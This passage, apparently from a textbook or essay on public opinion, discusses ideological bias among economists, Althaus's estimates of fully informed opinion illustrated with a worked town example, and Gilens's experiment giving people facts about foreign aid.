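This experiment shows that something besides the content of a statement affects what economists report as their professional opinion. Javdani and Chang call it ideological bias. The experiment can't show a gap in knowledge or values between economists and the public, since no members of the public took part. A critic can answer that it is reasonable to trust a statement more when it comes from someone with a strong record, if the statement is vague or outside the reader's specialty. That explanation fits less well with their finding that the effect was larger among economists further to the right politically. Either way, an average change of 7 percent is a reason to check experts' recommendations for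 the influence of their own outlook, but not to ignore their findings.

### What would better-informed citizens want?

The political scientist Scott Althaus used American election surveys that asked people their opinions on policy and tested their knowledge of politics. From these he estimated how each person would have answered if they had known as much as the best-informed respondents but kept their own income, education, age, race and other characteristics.

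The method differs from asking the best-informed people. Suppose half of a town's residents are rich and half are poor, and 70 percent of the rich but only 20 percent of the poor are well informed. The residents answer a question about a new benefit as follows.

| | Well-informed residents in favor (%) | Other residents in favor (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Rich** | 40 | 50 |
| **Poor** | 80 | 60 |

In a survey of the whole town, 53.5 percent would favor the benefit. If only well-informed residents could vote, support would drop to 49 percent and the benefit would fail, because most well-informed residents are rich. If every resident were that well informed, support would rise to 60 percent. Giving power to the people who know most can therefore move a decision away from what an informed public would want.

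In work published in 1998 and 2003, Althaus estimated that the public's opinions would shift by about 7 percentage points on average if everyone were well informed. A shift of that size would leave the majority unchanged on many questions. A well-informed public would be more permissive on some social issues, including abortion, and more skeptical of government action in the economy.

Althaus tries to isolate the effect of knowledge by holding people's circumstances constant, but circumstances are only a rough substitute for values. People who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbors in religious commitment or temperament, and may have picked up values as well as facts from the politicians and commentators they listen to. The knowledge tests make this problem worse because they include questions such as which party controls the House of Representatives, and learning the answer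 gives nobody a reason to change her mind about abortion. If well-informed people are more permissive about abortion, the cause is probably something else that goes with their knowledge.

An experiment can avoid this difficulty by giving facts to randomly chosen people. In 2001 the political scientist Martin Gilens told some Americans that foreign aid took up less than one cent of every dollar the government spent, and fewer of them then wanted to cut it. Their values had no time to change, so at least some of the demand for cuts must have come from a mistake about the facts. However, Gilens chose which fact to give them, and an equally true statement about aid money lost to corruption might have moved opinion the other way.
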